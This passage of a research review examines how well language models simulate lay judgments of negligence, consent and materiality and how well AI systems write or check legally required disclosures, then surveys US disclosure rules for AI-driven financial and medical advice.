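The first experiment came from Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021). Each participant read about four accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution, and judged whether that person was negligent. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. The verdicts and participants' confidence in them formed a 21-point score. Arbel gave the same accidents to seven models, with 99 personas each. The table shows how many points each change added to the score.

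| Change | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precaution is common | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

Common practice affected the judgments of both people and models more than cost did. This is some evidence that the models were not merely reciting text, because legal textbooks emphasise cost over common practice. Under the Hand formula, a well-known test of negligence, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size, and common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable.

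The effect sizes match much less well. Common practice affected people's judgments 4.5 times as much as cost did, but affected the models' judgments only 2.2 times as much. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, common practice did not have the largest effect.

The models' sensitivity to cost may be only partly a mistake. Cost had no statistically significant effect on Jaeger's 99 participants, but the study may have been too small to detect one. In later experiments, Jaeger found that cost somewhat influences lay judgments and that the probability of harm influences them most. The malpractice verdicts showed a similar pattern. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of cost on people in the original experiment had an upper limit of 2.56 points, well below the models' 4.41.

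### Consent obtained by a lie

The second experiment is closer to disclosure. It came from Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020). A customer buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the item is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the assistant describes the item truthfully but falsely says the purchase will earn points. Sommers called the first an essential lie and the second a material lie. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far the customer had consented.

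| Average rating | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much it mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Consent: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more, yet they also thought it left more of the customer's consent intact. According to Arbel, legal doctrine would predict the opposite. The models, playing 202 personas, showed the same pattern, and seven of the eight showed it individually on each question.

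A developer looking for material facts should therefore ask how much a fact matters, rather than whether someone who didn't know it had consented. Ranking the two lies by how much they undermine consent would put the lie about the item's identity above the lie about the points, even though the customer wanted the points and meant to give the item away.

The consent ratings also show why Arbel avoids raw scores. After the lie about the points, people's average rating was above the scale's midpoint, 4, while the models' was far below it. A checker that treated 4 as the dividing line would therefore find consent using people's ratings but not the models'. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent when someone was deceived.

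In the third experiment, a customer who had been promised "no fee" found a $2.99 charge in the small print. Like laypeople, all eight models rated the fee highest on whether a court would enforce it, lower on whether the customer had consented, and lowest on fairness. Five of the eight were closer overall to laypeople than to legally trained respondents, but chance could easily produce that split.

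Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter than how much it matters. In a completeness check, they would therefore be more useful for ranking candidate items than for deciding where to cut off the list. Simulated respondents might correctly rank the seizure warning above drowsiness, but whether drowsiness clears the threshold θ depends on its actual score. Even the ranking needs checking in each field, because the model closest to people was Mistral Medium on negligence but Grok-4-Fast on consent.

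### Answers in days, dollars and percentages

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared the raw answers that Arbel avoided. They put 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, to 500 people and 26 models from 2024 and 2025. About half the people said what amount they considered reasonable, and the rest said what amount they considered ideal. Each model, without a persona, said what amount was reasonable 20 times per question.

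Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia (2018), who argued that people's idea of a reasonable amount blends what is average with what is ideal. For example, if buyers usually return online purchases within four weeks but six would be ideal, people might consider a limit of about five weeks reasonable. Patel and colleagues report that Tobia's survey of more than 200 people supported this. So a developer who wants to know what patients actually want should write the prompt as "Would you want to know this?" rather than "Would a reasonable patient want to know this?", which also brings in what patients ought to want.

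One question about medical disclosure was what percentage of the available medical details a patient wants to hear from a doctor. A randomly chosen model answer was as likely to be higher than a randomly chosen human answer as lower. But the spread of the models' answers differed significantly from that of people's answers, as did the overall distribution.

This is a better match than on most of the questions, but it is little help in deciding which details to include. Two people who each want five out of ten details may not want any of the same ones.

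The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from that of the human answers on 20 of the 25 questions, and the direction differed significantly on 19. The models' answers usually clustered more tightly than the human answers. For landlords, nearly every model answer was 24 hours, as if a flexible standard were a fixed rule. Removing extreme human answers before the comparison probably made the difference in spread look smaller than it was.

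The spread of answers matters because the legal standard may not be based on the average person. Jaeger contrasts an average reasonable person, near the middle of the range, with an aspirational one, whom he places at about the 90th percentile of care. If 25% of pedestrians would notice a banana peel, someone who slips on it has met the average standard but not the aspirational one. Suppose people and models both give a median answer of 60% for medical details, but one person in ten wants at least 95% and hardly any model answer exceeds 70%. The models would then be good stand-ins only if the law used the average standard.

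### Whose judgment the models reflect

Some of the differences had a direction that should worry a developer. These are the median answers to six of the questions:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
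| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Months a former employee cannot work for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues read these answers as leaning towards governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for that. They also say that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a model answer of 90 days and a human answer of 10. The models may have been recalling a statute, since US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. For disclosure, the pollution question is the most troubling, because a simulated investor who expects better behavior from companies than real investors expect might find a record of past violations less important.

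Across all the questions, the models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over, and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of everyone else. The gaps ranged from 0.10 standard deviations for sex to 0.25 for education. Human groups rarely differed much on individual questions either. But even small gaps could matter if a developer used the same models to set requirements for millions of answers, and the people whose judgments the models match less well would have no way to notice.

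### Agreement among models

Seven of eight models reproducing Sommers's result looks like strong support, but the models are not independent witnesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it contradicts it. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* models is roughly:

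*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise *n* above 2.6. People share errors too, but less, and the comparable figure for them is 5.8. Even when all nine models agreed, they differed from the human majority about 9% of the time.

Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

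A panel of models can also hide real disagreement among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked one contested Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8, while three model judges all marked it between 5.5 and 6. More capable models did not move closer to the dissenting examiner's reading. If a court used such a panel to test whether reasonable minds could differ about an omission, too many cases would seem to have only one reasonable answer.

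Arbel's best reply is that the realistic alternative to simulation is often one judge's intuition rather than a good survey. Padfield's results suggest that this intuition can be poor, so even a flawed simulation might help a judge notice that ordinary investors see a statement differently. A developer can also check simulated respondents against people. It could survey people about 30 of 300 candidate facts, adjust the models' scores to match, and test the adjustment on another 30. If the adjustment worked on those too, the models could score the remaining 240. An adjustment that worked for facts about sedatives might still fail for facts about investment funds.

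### Shared blind spots

A different problem arises when one model writes the advice and another checks it. If neither thinks of seizures, the answer passes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler version, in which two models judge the same claims and both accept a false one. The rate at which this happens is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

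The two *p*s are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%.

Using a checker from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and read their verdicts from their internal activity as well as from their text. By one internal measure, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. By another measure, shared errors rose slightly. In the example above, the lower correlation would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the checker's error rate would reduce them to 2.9%. *Decision Models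 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two kinds of AI judge made correlated errors when grading against written criteria.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately, and any model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A developer could similarly ask a checker in one session whether the alprazolam reply contains everything important, and in another whether it leaves out something important. Two yeses would expose an error. But the test would not catch a checker that misses the seizure risk, because its wrong answers, yes and then no, would be consistent with each other.

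Omissions may be easier to fix than false beliefs in one respect, because the model often knows the missing fact. A checker that works from a panel's list only has to look for the fact, not think of it, so the blind spots that matter most are the panel's.

### Tests of materiality itself

Negligence, consent and landlords' notice all involve reasonableness, but securities and medical courts ask a different question about an omitted fact. No published study appears to have compared models' and people's answers to the legal test of materiality. The nearest comparison is Sommers's question about how much a lie mattered, where models' and people's averages were close (6.31 and 6.41 for the points). That case was easy because what the customer cares about is explicit in the story.

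In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how important disclosures were to a model alone. They wrote a risk disclosure, such as a large settlement payment, for each of 12 US companies and placed it in a company filing. They then compared the model's probability of selling the shares with its average probability when neutral passages of the same length replaced the disclosure. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, the disclosure raised the probability by 3.2 percentage points. As they added unrelated text, the effect became indistinguishable from noise once the filing reached somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, although the model could still state the disclosed facts when asked.

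This measures materiality fairly directly, as the effect of one fact on a decision when everything else relevant stays the same. It also suggests that a simulated investor reading a whole annual report might treat nearly every fact in it as immaterial. The effect in the longest filings rose to 8.5 points when a structured restatement of the key facts came just before the decision. The same fact can therefore seem trivial or important depending on where it appears. Liu and Liu did not test human investors, so their results cannot show which figure is closest to a person's reaction.

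Two other designs measure something narrower. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a model reads a disclosure and estimates how it would change an investor's belief about the share's return over the next quarter. The middle category covers evidence that is "mixed, immaterial, or balanced", so major good and bad news that offset each other can get the same score as trivial news. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) concerns insiders who use secret news about one company to trade another's shares. It compared a model's ratings of the links between companies with price movements on the day of the news, and the ratings did not predict those movements. The paper acknowledges that a one-day price movement is narrower than legal materiality, and it did not compare the ratings with experts' judgments.

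A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give people the 15 facts about stopping alprazolam from the survey proposed earlier, let each person keep five, and have simulated respondents make the same choice before the human results were published. For each fact, they could then compare the share of people who kept it with the share of simulated respondents who did. Nearly everyone, real or simulated, would presumably keep the seizure warning, so the informative comparisons would be on facts that about half the people kept.

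## Tests of AI systems that write and check disclosures

The law requires some documents, such as company filings and consent forms, to be complete, so researchers can test AI systems on them without simulating anyone's judgment. They still need a reference to score against, which may be a list of required items, a document that a professional wrote, experts' ratings, or a regulator's complaint that something was missing. Models score close to 100% against some of these references and below 30% against others.

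### Misleading passages with nothing false in them

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 294 passages from the filings of companies that the SEC later pursued for accounting misconduct. Models saw one passage at a time, usually from the managers' discussion of results, and had to decide whether it was misleading. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5.5 answered yes for 4.1% of the passages. The best of the eight models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before answering, did so for 24.5%.

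One passage came from the 2002 annual report of MQ Associates, which ran diagnostic imaging centres. It compared growth in the number of centres from 1997 to 2000 (7.6% a year) with faster growth in the market's revenue (12.3%). GPT-5.5 treated this as a balanced admission of weakness, found no false statement, and cleared the passage. Liu and colleagues call this approach "assertion-checking, not completeness-checking". MQ had set aside too little for adjustments to its bills, which inflated its revenue. The corrected accounts changed its 2002 result from a $1.2 million profit to a $3.7 million loss.

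Models also reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged the MQ passage because the passage did not make clear whether the company's own revenue was lagging. Both models flagged a passage from a bank, Premier Financial Bancorp, because it gave total assets of $62 million but loans of $332 million. The bank's misconduct was concealing losses and recording fictitious loans, and the models might well have missed it if the figures had been consistent.

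The test is somewhat unfair because a comparison of growth rates could not show that MQ had misjudged its bills. A human auditor with the same page would probably have cleared it too. A program that flagged everything would score 100%, so the Qwen model may be better at detecting problems than the others, or it may just flag more cases.

The results are still a warning for completeness checks, because a checker cannot find a missing fact unless it already knows the fact or can look it up. Medical advice is easier to check because a model has probably learned that stopping alprazolam can cause seizures, but it could not have learned what MQ had left out of its accounts.

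In another part of the benchmark, the models saw a company's original and corrected figures beside the managers' explanation of its results. Each of the eight models recognised at least 97% of the 34 bad explanations. This part also had no good explanations, so it could not test for false alarms, but models seem to notice a gap more easily when they are shown the missing information.

### Reviewing a filing as the SEC would

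Before a company first sells shares to the public, SEC staff read its draft filing and send comments, and the company's lawyers reply and revise. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 380 rounds of these reviews from 96 companies. One AI agent plays the SEC reviewer and another plays the company's lawyer, who can request facts from the company. The researchers split the SEC's real comments, which stay hidden, into 6,099 separate requirements.

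For example, a company might attribute 40% revenue growth to strong demand without saying what drove the demand. The reviewer has to notice this gap, and the lawyer has to obtain a breakdown and put it in the right document. A promise to add it later does not count. The researchers kept only comments that a reader could have made from the documents provided, so these omissions were easier to detect than MQ's.

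Even so, current models missed most of the requirements. With the same simple agent software, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash met 19.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 met 23.7%, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon in between. The best system, which used GPT-6.1 Sol and rewrote its own guidance after each batch of reviews, met 28.0%.

Most of the failures came from not noticing a requirement, which is the candidate-list problem in practice. The best system met about three-quarters of the requirements it noticed, but it had never noticed 87.6% of the requirements it failed to meet. Guidance learned from feedback raised the share of requirements that the reviewer noticed by only 1.4 percentage points, while the share that the lawyer met, measured on a fixed set of requirements, rose by 10.4 points.

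The agents also gave little sign that their work was incomplete. Every system finished at least 99% of the reviews, but none met all the requirements in more than 5.3% of them. The best system averaged 74 minutes per review, which is reasonable for a company filing but far too slow for checking a chatbot's answer before someone acts on it.

These scores depend on treating the SEC's comments as the correct list, though another group of officials might have asked for other things. No human reviewers took the test, so it is unclear how many of the comments a second SEC lawyer would have predicted. An agent that found an omission the SEC had missed got no credit for it. GPT-6.1 Sol graded every system, including those that used it, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often people agreed with its grades.

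### Finding a fact and weighing it

Models are much better at finding facts that a document contains. In *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures*, Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026) used a GPT-4.1 model to extract the results for each segment, or part, of a company's business from annual reports. In three samples of 30 reports each, the model correctly identified all 74 reports that described several segments. Its figures were 91–97% accurate for main segments and 77–88% accurate for finer breakdowns.

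"Completeness" in the title refers to gaps in a commercial database that researchers use. Adobe, for instance, splits its Digital Media segment into Creative Cloud and Document Cloud, but such databases typically leave out this level of detail. If Adobe had never published the split, the model would have had nothing to extract. Even in this narrower sense, the accuracy results don't fully measure completeness, because the researchers checked random samples of the figures the model had extracted, which could not include any it had overlooked.

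A model may also find a fact without using it. In Liu and Liu's experiment in the previous section, a risk disclosure stopped affecting a model's investment decision as the researchers added unrelated text. They found a similar pattern in 20 real annual reports. Removing a real disclosure from a short excerpt changed the probability of selling by an average of 3.7 percentage points, although the confidence interval just included zero. Removing it from the full report changed the probability by 0.0 points, even though the model correctly stated the disclosed facts in all 20 cases.

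More capable models were less affected by the length of the filing. In the original experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model's response fell from 10.5 to 3.4 points as the filing grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, whereas the main 9-billion-parameter model's response disappeared.

Liu and Liu also wrote milder and more severe versions of each disclosure. The smaller model's responses to the mildest and most severe versions differed by 23 points in a short filing but only 4 points in a long one. In the long filing, it still ordered two versions correctly 79% of the time, down from 93% in the short one. A checker that used a fixed importance threshold could therefore miss a severe omission in a long document that it would have caught in a short one.

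The structured restatement mentioned earlier restored the disclosure's influence, but the usual remedies did not. Giving the model more time to reason did not help. Splitting the filing into chunks and summarising each one removed the influence completely, even in short filings, because the summaries left the disclosure out. A checker should therefore extract the candidate facts first and judge each one beside the relevant text, without relying on a general summary.

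### Writing consent forms

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InformGen*, built a system that drafts consent forms for a clinical trial from its protocol, a study plan that usually runs to 50–100 pages. They tested the system on 900 trials, mostly of cancer treatments, using GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

InformGen complied almost perfectly with 18 rules that the researchers took from guidance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. A simpler system using the same models complied with only 73–75% of the rules on risks. The main difference was that InformGen received specific instructions for each section before writing it, while the simpler system had only general guidance. A developer could sensibly give a model a panel's list for alprazolam in the same way, but the score would then mainly show that the model can follow a list.

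The drafts did less well when compared with consent forms that people had written. Wang and colleagues took up to five key facts, such as the length of the study, from each section of the human-written form and checked whether the draft conveyed them correctly. The drafts correctly conveyed more than 85% of the facts about risks and procedures, but in a subset of 100 trials they correctly conveyed 75% of the facts about procedures. So a draft could satisfy nearly every rule and still omit or misstate facts that the human author had included.

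The wording of the rules helps explain this. One requires the form to describe "reasonably foreseeable risks", and under another it need not describe every possible risk. Both items on the list are standards that call for judgment. If a trial has six foreseeable risks and the draft describes four, a grader has to decide whether four is enough. GPT-4o did most of the grading and also wrote many of the drafts. In the sections on risks and procedures, it agreed with more than 80% of people's judgments that a draft had followed a rule and more than 85% of their judgments that it had not. This agreement is good, but not close enough to confirm a score near 100%.

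In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi and colleagues (2025) had Mistral's 8x22B model write the summary of key information that now opens most US research consent forms. Evaluators scored accuracy and completeness from 0 to 3. On risks, the model's summaries averaged 2.63 and the human-written ones 2.38, and no section showed a significant difference. This is weak evidence that the two were equally complete, because the study covered only four protocols, each scored by two of the paper's coauthors.

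The model also scored 100% on "actionability", compared with 0% for the human authors. This measure had a single item, whether the text explained how to give consent, and the researchers had written their prompts with the scoring items in mind.

Shortening an existing form creates a different problem, because the shorter version may describe risks less well. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to rewrite liver surgery consent forms from seven South Korean hospitals for a 12- or 13-year-old reader while keeping all essential information. The average form shrank from about 1,490 words to 1,110 and became much easier to read. But liver surgeons who did not know which version they were reading gave the description of risks an average score of 1.92 in the rewritten forms, compared with 2.29 in the originals.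 The difference was statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals and evaluators (p = 0.01), but not in a simpler comparison (p = 0.06).

The surgeons could not name a specific risk that was missing. The researchers examined the form whose risk score had fallen most and found that it still listed the main complications but had lost detail about how severe they could be and how doctors would manage them. A checker that searched for "liver failure" would pass both versions, although severity is part of what makes a risk material.

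In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared consent texts written by DeepSeek-V4-pro and by doctors at a Beijing hospital for the same 70 patients, who were starting powerful drugs for rheumatic diseases. Three specialists, who did not know which texts came from the model, gave the doctors' texts a median score of 50 and the model's texts 60, with higher scores for the model on risks, benefits and alternatives.

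But the model's texts had a hallucination rate of 27.1%, while the doctors' had none. Many of these errors were claims about the patient that the medical record did not support. Instructions to cover every topic may encourage a model to invent something when the record lacks the information. Omissions did not differ significantly between the two. The doctors wrote their texts after talking to the patient and may have explained more aloud, which the comparison does not capture.

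### Lists compared with standards

Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, tested the same models on two kinds of legal requirement. European law requires a digital "passport" for batteries, with fixed fields for things like hazardous substances. It also requires organisations to write an impact assessment before they use personal data in risky ways, but describes the contents only in general terms. Five models wrote each document 20 times under each of four sets of instructions.

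When the instructions contained the text of the battery regulation, every model included every required field in every run. The impact assessments varied much more. On a consistency scale where 1 means every run contained the same fields, GPT-4o scored 0.49 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 when the instructions quoted the law. Both scores rose to 0.77 when the instructions expanded the law's four general components into 21 specific items.

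The effect of naming the 21 items is better evidence than the contrast between batteries and data protection, because the task stayed the same and only the instructions changed. But naming the items makes it likely that the same headings will appear each time, whatever the model writes under them. A complete set of fields may not be enough, since only 13 of the 400 battery passports passed every technical check. The researchers built their own reference for the impact assessments from two published templates, so the completeness scores partly measure agreement with their reading of the law.

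When someone else has chosen what to assess, models can sometimes apply a legal standard much as experts do. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had ten models rate how well 120 excerpts complied with the EU's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' median for all but seven excerpts. This measure is generous because one point could separate a compliant document from a doubtful one. Some models tended to be more lenient than the experts, which is a dangerous bias in a completeness check.

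The table sets the main results side by side.

| Reference | Task | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Follow FDA rules in a consent form | Wang and colleagues | Close to 100% of rules |
| Fixed list | Fill in a battery passport | Bücheler and colleagues | 100% of fields, given the regulation |
| Human-written document | Convey the same facts about risks and procedures | Wang and colleagues | Over 85% of facts |
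| Expert opinion | Rate compliance with the AI Act | *AIReg-Bench* | Best model within one point on 94% of excerpts |
| Expert opinion | Write consent text for a patient | Xie and colleagues | Median score 60, against 50 for doctors |
| Regulators' comments | Review and revise a company filing | Zhang and colleagues | 20–28% of requirements |
| Regulators' findings | Recognise a misleading passage | Liu and colleagues | 4–25% of passages |

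Models score best where the law lists what must be disclosed. Weaker models do not explain the low scores at the bottom of the table, because GPT-4o wrote many of the nearly perfect consent forms and the filing reviews used some of the strongest models of late 2026.

But the tasks differ in other ways. The systems that wrote consent forms and battery passports had instructions on what to include, whereas the agents that reviewed filings never saw the SEC's comments. Regulators' findings also come from documents with known faults, including faults that companies had deliberately hidden. The percentages measure different things, so the gap between 100% and 28% does not show how much better a list is than a standard.

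A fairer experiment would use the same questions and score the answers against the same reference. Researchers could ask a model 100 questions about stopping different medicines. In half the sessions it would receive a panel's list, and in the other half only an instruction to include whatever a reasonable patient would find significant. They could then score both sets of answers against the facts that patients in a survey had chosen to keep. The panel should not see the survey results, or the list would have an unfair advantage.

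### What a consent template leaves out

Most consent templates check whether a text covers certain topics, so a high score does not show that a reasonable patient was told enough. Shi and colleagues used a scoring form with an item for whether the text describes or lists potential side effects or risks. The chatbot's original reply about alprazolam would pass this item because it covers drowsiness, alcohol and dependence, even though it does not mention seizures.

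Using a human-written form as the reference catches some of these gaps, but it brings back the professional standard, because the form records what doctors or researchers chose to disclose. If a maternity hospital's form left out shoulder dystocia, as Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician did, an AI draft would get the same score whether or not it mentioned the risk.

Like an official list, a single form also cannot allow for unusual patients, such as the retired accountant who sings in a choir.

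Researchers studying AI-written medical documents have rarely tested patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, discusses studies of AI-written or AI-edited documents in plastic, oral and general surgery. None of the studies showed that patients understood more or made better decisions. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, another review, found ten papers on AI-written consent documents. In one, non-medical staff and plastic surgeons rated documents for eye surgery, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

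Ratings from lay people are a step towards the reasonable patient test, but someone who has never heard of a risk cannot notice that it is missing. A better study would show patients the AI's text, tell them which known risks it left out, and ask which of those they would have wanted to know about before deciding.

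## What disclosure law now asks of AI advice

Firms and doctors who have a legal duty to disclose material facts still have that duty when software writes the words. But the duty comes from a relationship, such as the one between a broker and a customer or a doctor and a patient. The company behind a general chatbot usually has no such relationship with its users. It never proposed a treatment to the woman taking alprazolam, so neither *Canterbury* nor *Montgomery* clearly obliged it to warn her about seizures.

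### Advisers and brokers who use AI

US law treats investment advisers as fiduciaries. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides their obligation into two duties. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate each conflict of interest, or to disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

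Regulation Best Interest has held brokers, who carry out trades for customers, to a similar standard since 2020. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must disclose all material facts about the terms of their relationship, including fees, and about its conflicts of interest. The SEC takes the meaning of "material" from *Basic*, so the reasonable investor test already applies to these disclosures when a broker gives advice through AI.

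Most of these facts are about the broker rather than the investment. A broker's chatbot that recommended the private credit fund in the earlier example would have to disclose the fee and any payment from the fund's manager. The regulation's disclosure clause does not mention risks such as suspended redemptions, which come under a separate duty of care that governs what the broker recommends. If the $20,000 is the user's emergency savings, the broker probably should not recommend the fund at all, and a warning might not fix the mistake. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, similarly predicts that a broker would breach the regulation by relying on a generic AI answer that does not account for when the customer will need the money.

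The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, also holds firms responsible for what they send to investors, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applies this to AI tools that firms buy from vendors. One FINRA rule prohibits omitting a material fact if the omission would make the communication misleading, so it covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

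FINRA lets firms link to further explanation, but the message itself must not be misleading without the link. If a broker's chatbot wrote that investors in a fund can withdraw every quarter, the same message would have to disclose that withdrawals may be suspended. A completeness check based on this rule would have to ignore anything the user could learn only by clicking.

Regulators found problems with automated advice before chatbots became popular. The SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reports on inspections of "robo-advisers", which typically build portfolios from clients' answers to a questionnaire. Almost every adviser examined received a deficiency letter, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The SEC Declares You All Fail*. The faults included weak compliance programmes, advice that did not serve the client's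 best interest, and advertising that was inaccurate or incomplete. The letters don't show how often the advice itself was incomplete, because the SEC doesn't choose firms at random and a letter may concern poor procedures rather than bad advice.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Investment advisers' duties have barely changed. Law360's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026) describes them as unchanged "as yet", and FINRA's *GenAI*, a new section of its 2026 oversight report, repeats that existing rules apply. Regulators' supervision of advisers is changing more. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive software. The law firm Proskauer expects examiners to ask instead whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its AI tool.

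In February 2026 Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, suggested that a fund could offer an AI agent trained on its offering documents to answer investors' questions about fees or redemptions. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) reports that he left open whether the model would count as marketing or have to register as an adviser. Such an agent would be easier to check than most, because the fund's documents would supply much of the candidate list.

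A proposal by FINRA (2026) would make brokers' communications harder to check. A qualified supervisor must now approve most written messages before a firm sends them to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. This is impractical for a chatbot that writes thousands of replies. The proposal would let each firm decide which messages need prior approval, based on factors such as how complex the product is and whether the message recommends it.

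The proposal would also delete a list of required disclosures for messages that recommend securities, including whether the writer has a financial interest in the security. Firms would instead follow the general requirement that messages be fair and balanced. A program can easily check for a statement about financial interests, but assessing fairness and balance takes judgment. Regulation Best Interest would still require brokers to disclose material conflicts when they make a recommendation to a retail customer. Comments on the proposal closed on September 11, 2026.

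FINRA also gives figures on how well human approval works. From 2023 to 2025, firms filed 1,315 communications that contained certain fund rankings or comparisons. A supervisor had to approve each one before filing, yet FINRA found 176 (13%) noncompliant. FINRA considers this rate fairly low, and not all the faults were omissions.

### When a general chatbot gives investment advice

The Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising on securities for compensation, but it excludes publishers. A developer that charges for a chatbot might be covered, since users ask it about investments, unless the developer counts as a publisher. Caspi, Felber and Gillis, in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, explain that a publication qualifies for the exclusion if its advice is impersonal, its commentary is disinterested, and it circulates generally and regularly.

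A chatbot that describes how private credit funds work resembles a financial newsletter. If the user mentions later in the same conversation that the $20,000 is her emergency fund, and the chatbot changes its recommendation, it looks more like an adviser. This gives developers a reason not to have the chatbot ask about a user's circumstances, because asking makes the developer more likely to count as an adviser, even though it also makes the advice more complete.

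Users of a general chatbot normally know which company runs it, so Caspi and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that nobody is clearly identifiable to hold liable for its financial advice. But it is unclear whether that company has an adviser's duties. Rule 10b-5 doesn't require an advisory relationship, but it requires at least recklessness. An investor who lost money because a model happened to omit a fact would have trouble proving recklessness.

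### Utah's prescribing pilots

Medical advice raises the same problem when software takes over part of a doctor's job. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which AI handles prescription renewal requests. The AI can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine if it is on an approved list and a licensed provider has already prescribed it. The AI cannot renew controlled drugs such as alprazolam.

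The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the user four things:

1. Doctronic's name and contact details.
2. That the user is dealing with generative AI.
3. How the company will use and share the user's data.
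4. How to complain to the state.

The user must acknowledge this information before continuing. A checker could verify all four items in seconds, but none of them is about the medicine. Suppose a woman has become pregnant since her doctor prescribed lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and she asks to renew it. The system's clinical questions might reveal the pregnancy, but Doctronic could make every disclosure on the list without mentioning the risk to the fetus.

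It is also unclear who must warn the patient. The state has agreed not to discipline a prescriber who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient. But the agreement waives no disclosure law, and patients can still sue Doctronic. It also holds the AI to most of the requirements for telehealth providers, which a patient could cite as evidence that the AI had taken the doctor's place. A court would still have to decide whether a software company owes the duty that *Canterbury* imposed on doctors.

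According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before Doctronic's AI can act alone. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%. If a serious problem affected 1 in 500 renewals, there would be about a 61% chance that it didn't appear in the first 250. Doctronic also has to report how often its AI and the physicians agree, but that measures agreement on whether to renew the prescription, so they could agree every time even if patients were never told about an important risk.

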